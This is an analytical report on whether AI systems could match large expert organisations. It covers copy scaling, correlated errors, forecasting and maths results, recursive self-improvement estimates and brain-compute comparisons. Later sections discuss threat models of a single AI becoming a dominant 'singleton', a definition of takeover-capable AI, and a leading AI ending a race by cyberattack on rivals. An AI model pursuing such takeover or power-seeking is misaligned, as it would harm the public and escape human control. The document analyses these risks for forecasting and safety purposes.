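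The definition uses the 2010 date because experts with newer technology could use AI themselves and, given enough time, might even build a superintelligence to solve the problem. "Well-coordinated" sets the bar above any real company, since the AI is compared with the best that a group of ideal size, drawn from the whole human population, could achieve. But the definition also counts millions of AI copies working in parallel as one system, which makes the bar easier to reach.

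Nobody can run this test, because each task would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. All the evidence is therefore indirect.

### Advantages that grow with compute

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that increase with more or faster hardware. Some help a single instance, while others help only a group of copies.

| Advantage | Example | What it mainly helps |
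|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | A single instance |
| Thinking speed | Reasoning faster, or along several lines at once | A single instance |
| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | A single instance |
| Moving between computers | Switching to better hardware, perhaps while running | Both |
| Exact copying | Duplicating an agent along with everything it has learned | Many copies |
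| Sharing experience | Training every copy on what each one has encountered | Many copies |

A company cannot copy its employees, so when it needs another expert on its product, it has to hire and train one. An AI developer can duplicate an agent that already knows the project. The developer can also train one copy as a specialist, run thousands of copies of that specialist, and stop them when the work is done. Chip research took more than four decades to grow 18-fold, but Genewein and colleagues think a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking hardware away from other work.

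Fast communication could also simplify large organisations. Companies need layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could, in principle, talk to every member of the organisation. But the agent-team experiments showed that fast communication doesn't remove every coordination problem.

Copies of an AI system can pool the raw results of their learning only while they remain versions of the same model. An agent may also learn less by studying a recording of another agent's actions than by acting, because the recording can leave out information the agent needs to make the decisions itself.

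Most of these advantages speed up thinking, but a lot of research involves waiting. If a ten-year project includes three years of experiments that nobody can shorten or run in parallel, an AI that did everything else instantly would still take three years, which falls short of the requirement to be ten times faster.

### Copies share their errors

Exact copying also reproduces a model's mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty such answers contain as much information as 1.1 independent ones, by the formula for effective team size, and no number of further answers would add much.

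Using different models helped less than we might hope. Single answers from two different models still had a correlation of 0.591, which limits a group's effective size to about 1.7. On three of the four data sets, averaging across models reduced their shared bias by less than 5%, whereas independent errors would have reduced it almost fourfold.

A better way of combining the answers can't remove this limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, even with the best possible rule for combining answers, the group's chance of error falls towards a floor above zero as members join. The proof uses a standard statistical model and assumes that every pair of AI models has the same positive correlation.

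Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model tried to infer a teammate's state of mind in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, partly because some teammates were harder to read than others. After adjusting for this and for the model's accuracy, three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected. Two smaller models, Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no excess.

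These limits apply only when every copy answers the same question. But when the copies divide up a project, shared errors could still matter if the whole project depends on one judgement, such as which design to use. A thousand copies reviewing a bad design may all miss the same flaw and approve it.

A blind spot could also be a missing concept. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model whose training text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. A million copies would lack them too, at least at first. But human experts also share textbooks and teachers, and people took generations to develop those ideas. A fair test would therefore compare the blind spots of AI copies with those of human experts, and nobody has measured both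 on the same large problem.

### How many copies would match 10,000 experts?

Suppose a human group's output grows as its size to the power 0.7. Then 10,000 experts produce 10,000^0.7, or about 631 times as much as one expert. Suppose also that an AI model is exactly as good as one expert. If *n* copies work *s* times as fast as people, and their output grows as *n* to the power *a*, they match the 10,000 experts when

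s × n^a = 631

To meet the yardstick, the AI must also do ten years' work in one year. If ten years of work produce ten times as much as one year, the target rises from 631 to 6,310.

| Assumption about the copies | Copies needed to match 10,000 experts | Copies needed to do ten years' work in one |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.9, human speed | 1,300 | 17,000 |
| Exponent 0.5, human speed | 400,000 | 40 million |
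| Exponent 0.5, ten times human speed | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Hard ceiling below 631, human speed | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Making every copy ten times as fast multiplies output by ten. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies (an exponent of 0.5), achieving the same gain by adding copies would take 100 times as many.

The human exponent of 0.7 is an assumption. It is higher than the best estimates for large open-source teams and most estimates for research because the comparison is with an unusually well-coordinated organisation. If the human exponent were 0.9, the 10,000 experts would produce about 4,000 times as much as one expert, and matching them would take about 16 million copies with an exponent of 0.5. If it were 0.5, the same as the copies' exponent, 10,000 copies would be enough.

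The main argument for giving the copies an exponent of 0.9 is that they communicate better than people. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that copies might exchange their internal states at terabytes per second, while people exchange about one word per second. Copies might also avoid office politics, since they needn't compete for promotion. Nearly linear returns are plausible for work that splits easily into independent parts, such as searching code for security flaws. But nobody has measured an exponent this high for thousands of agents doing the varied work of a company.

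If the exponent is instead 0.5, copies hinder each other about as much as people on large software projects do. This may be too pessimistic for future models, but some of today's self-organised AI teams do worse.

Some models could work ten times as fast as a person, depending on how many tokens they need. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. If AI needed the same number of tokens for the same work, it would be ten times as fast at 80 tokens a second. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so working ten times as fast would require about 280 to 2,800 tokens a second. Millidge puts the maximum for today's models at a few thousand tokens a second, and larger models are slower.

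To match 10,000 experts, a single instance of an expert-level model would have to work 631 times as fast as a person. That would take about 5,000 tokens a second even if the model needed no more tokens than a person, and at least 17,000 if it used tokens at GPT-5's rate. Today, one instance could therefore match the 10,000 only if it were also far better than an individual expert.

The hard ceiling rests on the evidence about shared errors. If every copy answers the same question, a correlation above 0.0016 between their errors keeps the effective size below 631, and the measured correlations are hundreds of times higher. But 10,000 people answering the same question wouldn't count as 631 independent people either. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only about ten. An AI could beat the whole group on such a question by being more accurate than its members, and extra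 copies would add little.

### Are there enough copies?

Epoch AI estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI's models were producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by 240,000 tokens per person per working day gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 used for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods to get its estimate of 7 million.

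If those workers had been as good as experts in every respect, there would easily have been enough of them to match 10,000 people, even at an exponent of 0.5. Doing ten years' work in one year at human speed would have taken 40 million of them, which is within the interval but well above the central estimate. But Epoch AI counts digital workers only on tasks that AI can already do. If a model can write code but can't decide which product to build, running more copies of it won't replace a company.

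The exponent also affects whether copies would be cheaper than people. On software tasks it could do, GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for work that would take an engineer an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At these prices, 10,000 engineers would cost $500,000 to $1 million an hour. Matching them with copies of GPT-5 would cost $1,300 to $13,000 an hour with an exponent of 0.9, but $400,000 to $4 million with an exponent of 0.5. Poor coordination could eliminate the saving, although AI prices have been falling quickly.

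AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a much larger workforce by the end of 2027, when a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. Even if each copy were only as good as an expert, their combined output with an exponent of 0.5 would be 50,000 times that of one person, far above the target of 6,310. With a ceiling of ten effective members, it would be only 500 times, too little to match the 10,000 experts even without the requirement to finish faster. This is a forecast, and how well the copies would combine is as uncertain as how many there will be.

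### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting provides some of the best direct comparisons, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody knows the answers in advance. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a regular contest that Metaculus runs between a team of ten professional forecasters, selected for their track records, and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals get three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots get only the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bot team using other questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't help a bot get selected.

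On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
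|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

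The bots were fast enough to meet the yardstick, but they were compared with ten people rather than tens of thousands. A larger team of forecasters isn't necessarily better, though. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, finds that bots are close to the accuracy of the whole Metaculus crowd, which is less accurate than the professionals. A few good forecasters can therefore beat a much larger group. Adding bots also stopped helping beyond a certain point, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. That drop doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because the bots were added in order from best record to worst.

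The bot team also isn't quite one AI system, because different people built the bots, although many of the bots used the same few models. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July 2026 that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done since.

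Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of these questions are too easy to settle from existing data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The systems might also be repackaging prices from prediction markets instead of forecasting independently. Good Judgment has an interest here because decision-makers come to it for forecasts. But its point about the questions is fair, since organisations often need to forecast unusual events for which there is little data.

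AI also does well in open forecasting competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Together, these results suggest that AI is about as good as the best small human teams at short-term forecasting. They are much weaker evidence about how well AI could run an organisation, because that also requires choosing what to forecast and acting on the answer.

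### Problems that whole fields had left open

Famous open problems in mathematics allow comparisons with much larger groups, because entire fields have failed to solve them. The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest case. AI has also produced a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues add examples of AI doing large amounts of work, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security faults in the Linux kernel.

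These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. On at least some problems, one developer's system has achieved in days what a field had not achieved in decades, despite the limits on copies.

But the successes are a selected sample. Suppose a company tries 500 famous problems and solves five. The five proofs are real and may be historic, but the system's success rate is 1%, which is too low for a yardstick that requires reliability. We would also need to know about the failures, which companies have less reason to publish.

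The age of a problem is also a poor measure of how much work people put into it. A question can stay open for 90 years while only a few dozen people work on it seriously at any time, which is far less effort than 10,000 experts working full time for ten years. The AI also learned from everything those people had published, including work from after 2010, so part of its achievement was finishing what they had started.

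Testing AI systems on problems that someone else chose in advance avoids most of the selection. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymous answers. The organisers knew that every problem had a solution of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra, the model it uses, solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved none.

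This is better evidence of reliability than a famous proof, but the problems were much smaller. The last few successes can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much.

All of these problems came with a clear statement of what would count as a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether an AI could come up with general relativity without such a statement, using only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he said no system could. Most of what large organisations do lies between these extremes, since they have to find the right question but rarely need a discovery on the scale of general relativity.

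### One mind or many?

People who agree that AI could outperform large organisations still disagree about whether one system would come to dominate. Yudkowsky expects that one could, because a system that improves its own thinking can use each gain to make the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project that improves quickly enough may gain a decisive advantage before its nearest rival catches up. It may then become a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions at the highest level. Human empires and companies that get ahead often lose their lead through internal conflict, but copies of one AI might all pursue the same goal and so could keep growing without breaking apart.

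AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea that a lone mind could rapidly improve its own intelligence in the 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human ability lies in our civilisation rather than in individual brains. Its surroundings would therefore soon limit a better brain on its own. Science also improves its own tools, yet it seems to progress at a fairly steady pace while using far more people and money.

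In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also see intelligence as social. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. The three expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together. They warn that policies aimed at a single giant mind may target something that never exists.

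They also cite evidence from inside AI models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often work through a problem as if several people were discussing it, where one voice proposes an idea and another questions it. Prompting the models to do more of this made them more accurate on hard problems. Models also began to do this when training rewarded only correct answers, so debate seems to be a useful way to reason.

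But a debate inside one model is still part of one system. This evidence concerns how a powerful AI might work, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom are mainly concerned with whether its parts would serve one goal. A million copies that argue and then carry out a single plan would be both a society and a dominant agent. The social view is a stronger objection to an isolated genius than to a well-organised company of copies. Chollet's argument has a similar weakness, because the copies start with much of human culture, and a developer can give them libraries, tools and laboratories.

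Millidge offers a different reason to expect many powerful systems. A leader pulls away only if its capability doubles many times before its rivals catch up. A six-month lead makes a system four times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every three months, but about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. Millidge says Yudkowsky's early work assumed doublings within seconds or hours. Today, training a new model takes about three to six months, which makes a runaway lead unlikely in a close race.

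Sublinear returns would narrow the gap further, because a large lead in compute would bring a much smaller lead in output. Rivals could also join forces. A leader twice as strong as each of its rivals could defeat any one of them but might lose to three together. Millidge therefore expects, with little confidence, that several powerful AIs will balance one another.

The argument depends on which returns we measure. Millidge relies partly on prediction error, which extra compute seems to improve least, while the trend in task length is much steeper. In a direct contest, even a small lead can be decisive, and a successful cyberattack on a rival's computers could end the race before any coalition forms. Millidge also thinks copies of an AI could avoid most of the coordination problems that limit human organisations. If so, a leading AI could keep gaining from size long after a human company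 or empire would have stopped.

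## Can AI research done by AI turn diminishing returns into accelerating progress?

AI that does AI research might improve faster and faster, which could put its developer far ahead of rivals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, and that workforce builds still better systems. The loop doesn't need more chips, because researchers can improve software, meaning the model designs, training methods and data that determine what a given amount of hardware can do.

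### How can diminishing returns lead to acceleration?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The hardware stays the same, so doubling the software's efficiency allows twice as many researchers to run. The first doubling takes two papers, which a single researcher writes in two months. Suppose each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. The second then takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling also takes 25% less time than the one before. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

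The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency is then proportional to cumulative effort to the power *r*, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

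| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. With an *r* of 0.7, software would still become about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

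In the equation economists use for research, *r* is the parallelisation exponent λ divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress can therefore accelerate even if adding researchers has strongly sublinear returns, as long as β is smaller than λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, doubling efficiency makes the same number of researchers 24% slower at finding further improvements, but it also doubles the number of researchers, which speeds up progress by 41%. Overall, progress becomes 7% faster. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, it would become 15% faster, so a lower λ makes the acceleration gentler.

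### How large is *r*?

We can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how quickly software efficiency and human research effort have grown. Forethought collected these estimates, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
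| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, though that estimate measures training efficiency, not how many copies can run on the same chips.

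Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements in how people use finished models. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more hardware every year and AI systems doing the research might not. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

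*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a later estimate that is close to the dividing line. It compares threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency with roughly threefold yearly growth in research effort, which gives an *r* of about 1. But it also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1. Research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made total research effort grow faster without a matching increase in efficiency growth, *r* would be lower.

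### A philosophical case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (summarised by Harris) that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume too much growth. He thinks a claim of accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude needs unusually strong evidence. He doubts such growth because good ideas get harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess.

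Rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because *r* already accounts for that difficulty. In image recognition, an *r* of 1.4 means each doubling took 64% more work than the last. That is a steep rise, but the work required would have to double each time to cancel out a workforce twice as large.

Whether performance grows linearly depends on the scale used to measure it. Steady gains in Elo points, for example, are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, which is the same whatever units are used to score its capability.

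Physical limits will eventually stop the process, but they may be far above human ability. Forethought notes that people vary widely in ability, and that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. This suggests that learning could become much more efficient. But *r* could fall below 1 long before software reaches those limits, so Thorstad is right to ask for evidence that growth would last. Bottlenecks are the most serious of these concerns, because past estimates of *r* come from a period when every input to research was growing.

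### Can extra researchers replace compute?

AI researchers need compute to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

If the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of chips, the result depends on how well researchers can replace experiments. In this invented example, research depends equally on labour and compute, and compute stays fixed:

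| How well labour replaces compute | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 51 times | 5,000 times |
| Partly (output grows as the square root of labour) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Poorly (the scarcer input sets a ceiling) | 2 times | 2 times |

In the middle row, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 41%. This halves the effective *r*, so an *r* of 1.4 would behave like 0.7 and progress would slow down.

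In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute at leading AI companies. Their basic model implied that it could do so fairly well. But when they accounted for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grew, they found that labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of one would limit the value of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive.

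OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that compute was scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and the compute researchers used to train and experiment on them fell by 59% in a week. Greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting for compute, although this was only one week at one company.

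Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware could run more experiments each year. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for agents.

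Small experiments are less useful if the best algorithms only help in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for text prediction improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Once hardware stopped growing, improvements that depend on larger models might run out. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suited larger models because they expected to have more compute, and with fixed hardware they might find others.

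*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree widely about whether dependence on compute would block the loop. A company could test this by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute, then measuring each team's progress. It could use AI agents as the extra labour to reduce the cost.

### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

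Even with enough chips for every experiment, researchers might still get in each other's way. In Trammell's model, progress also depends on parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or parallelisation technology. If a company can run ten million AI researchers but its tools let only 100,000 of them work productively, the other 9.9 million add nothing until the tools improve.

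Even if *r* is above 1, there are then three possible outcomes:

| How quickly parallelisation technology improves | What happens after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as quickly as research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the usual model |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only quickly enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

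If *r* is below 1, the loop on fixed hardware doesn't explode in any of these cases. Estimates of *r* are therefore still useful, but a high estimate is no longer enough to predict an explosion.

AI researchers can share knowledge much faster than people, so automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Developers could also make individual researchers more intelligent or train copies to think in different ways. But some steps in training runs would still have to happen in order, and a million researchers would still need a million useful tasks. Trammell concludes only that these limits help determine whether and when an explosion happens.

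Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would measure progress over a fixed period and look for the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work. They would also need to separate the progress lost to working in parallel from the progress lost as the problem gets harder. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can work together usefully. That result matters most for judging which of the three outcomes to expect. Existing experiments with small agent teams can't provide it, because an extra agent may help a team of ten but add nothing to a team of a million.

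### How long does each round take?

When *r* is above 1, the simple formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time. At an *r* of 1.2, if the first doubling takes a month, all later doublings together take about eight more months. Nobody expects this to happen, since software would reach some limit first.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, identifies another obstacle. An improved system can't help design its successor until someone has built it, so each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Suppose every round takes three months, and the four rounds in a year multiply the system's capability by 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total gain is 120-fold, and growth is faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round also shrinks quickly towards zero.

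Eth and Davidson expected AI to shorten training. For example, if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Ord agrees that each round of AI improvement could become much shorter but thinks some minimum time will remain. In that case, progress would accelerate as AI took over people's work, then continue at a faster exponential rate and eventually level off.

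A faster exponential could still be dangerous. If AI research became ten times as fast and stayed that fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether growth will explode, because the strength of the feedback loop may change later.

### How strong is the loop today?

People still do much of the research, so today's loop is weaker than *r* alone would suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the loop's strength by multiplying three effects. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point gained raises research effort by some percentage, and if *r* is 1, each 1% increase in effort eventually improves efficiency by 1%. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the resulting improvement in efficiency is larger than the initial 1%,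 which requires each point on the index to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

The best available evidence implies a smaller increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If we treat these as gains over the same 16 points, the model gives the following strengths, where anything above 1 is self-sustaining:

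| Productivity gain over 16 points | Strength of the loop if *r* is 1 | If *r* is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster staff don't speed up every part of research. Even with that figure, the loop would have little more than half the required strength if *r* is 1, though it would already be strong enough if *r* is 2.1. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *r*, which outsiders can't estimate precisely.

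Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart links to the same model. In that model, a shortfall that large would mean 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The difference between Naam's estimate and the paper's could therefore come entirely from how much AI is helping researchers.

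Naam's main evidence of diminishing returns comes from OpenAI. Naam reports that token use per researcher there grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply a returns exponent of about 0.1. They probably come from the charts in *Research acceleration*, which reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026.

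But much of the gap could come from how little researchers used agents at first. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed near zero through February, then rose to about $600 by late August. If agents initially produced 0.5% of a researcher's experiments and people produced the rest, then with linear returns, 124 times as many tokens would bring the agents' contribution to 62% of the original total. Output would rise 1.6-fold. The figures are therefore compatible with both linear and steeply diminishing returns to agents. OpenAI's compute also grew over the same period, so the figures don't isolate the effect of agents, and a count of experiments doesn't measure how useful they were.

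Other measurements show large increases in activity but differ in how closely they track research progress:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent working time at OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks by agents at OpenAI | More than half needed human help |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eightfold growth from 2024 to mid-2026 |
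| Choices about how to continue research at Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time |

The amount of code written is easy to measure but may have little to do with discoveries. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, and earlier Claude models made better decisions than people only 50% of the time. OpenAI reports that its agents still do very little high-level planning. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up a larger share of research time.

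METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. This is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up progress even if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

A loop that is weak today may not stay weak. At present, a better model can add only so much research because people still do some of the work. If AI could do every research task, doubling the number of copies would double the supply of researchers, as in Forethought's example. Naam rightly points out that returns would still diminish, so whether progress accelerated would depend on whether *r* stayed above 1 with limited compute and on how many copies could work together.

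### What would accelerate?

AI might speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became free, training would still cost half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other stage. The parts that speed up first are likely to be those with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster.

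A loop could also make AI much better at AI research without making it equally better at other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Mathematics and software might advance very quickly, and work that is harder to check more slowly. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that models' limited ability to learn has made them less productive. Narrow progress could still spread if AI researchers discovered, for example, how to make models learn efficiently from new experience.

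Progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, because better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. In the model, the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would together be enough for acceleration. This acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because companies would also have to build data centres and power supplies.

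## How much compute would a dangerous system need?

People who estimate how much compute a dangerous system would need often have different dangers in mind. One is an AI that helps someone cause mass harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A single copy of a model might be enough to contribute to harm on that scale.

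The other danger is an AI that can overpower human institutions. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of gaining control of most resources, assuming nobody else had powerful AI. It could act alone, help its developers seize power or side with a hostile country. One reader objected that today's models might already qualify, because any major power with a monopoly on AI could go on to build much stronger AI. Greenblatt then suggested a stricter test, under which an AI qualifies only if realistic action by governments and companies over the next few months could no longer prevent a takeover.

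For either danger, we need to know the training compute, in FLOP, and the speed of the hardware that runs the trained model, in FLOP/s. Hardware speed matters because a model that needs a million copies to take over can't do it if its owner can run only a thousand.

### Comparing computers with brains

The oldest method uses the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith thought the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s was below 10%.

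Carlsmith relied mostly on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, or 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal, imitating the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method scales up from the retina, which computers can partly imitate. A simple model of the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, while neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately give 10^16 to 10^20.

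Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match at peak speed |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 15,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 or 2 |

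Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better engineer might need half as many.

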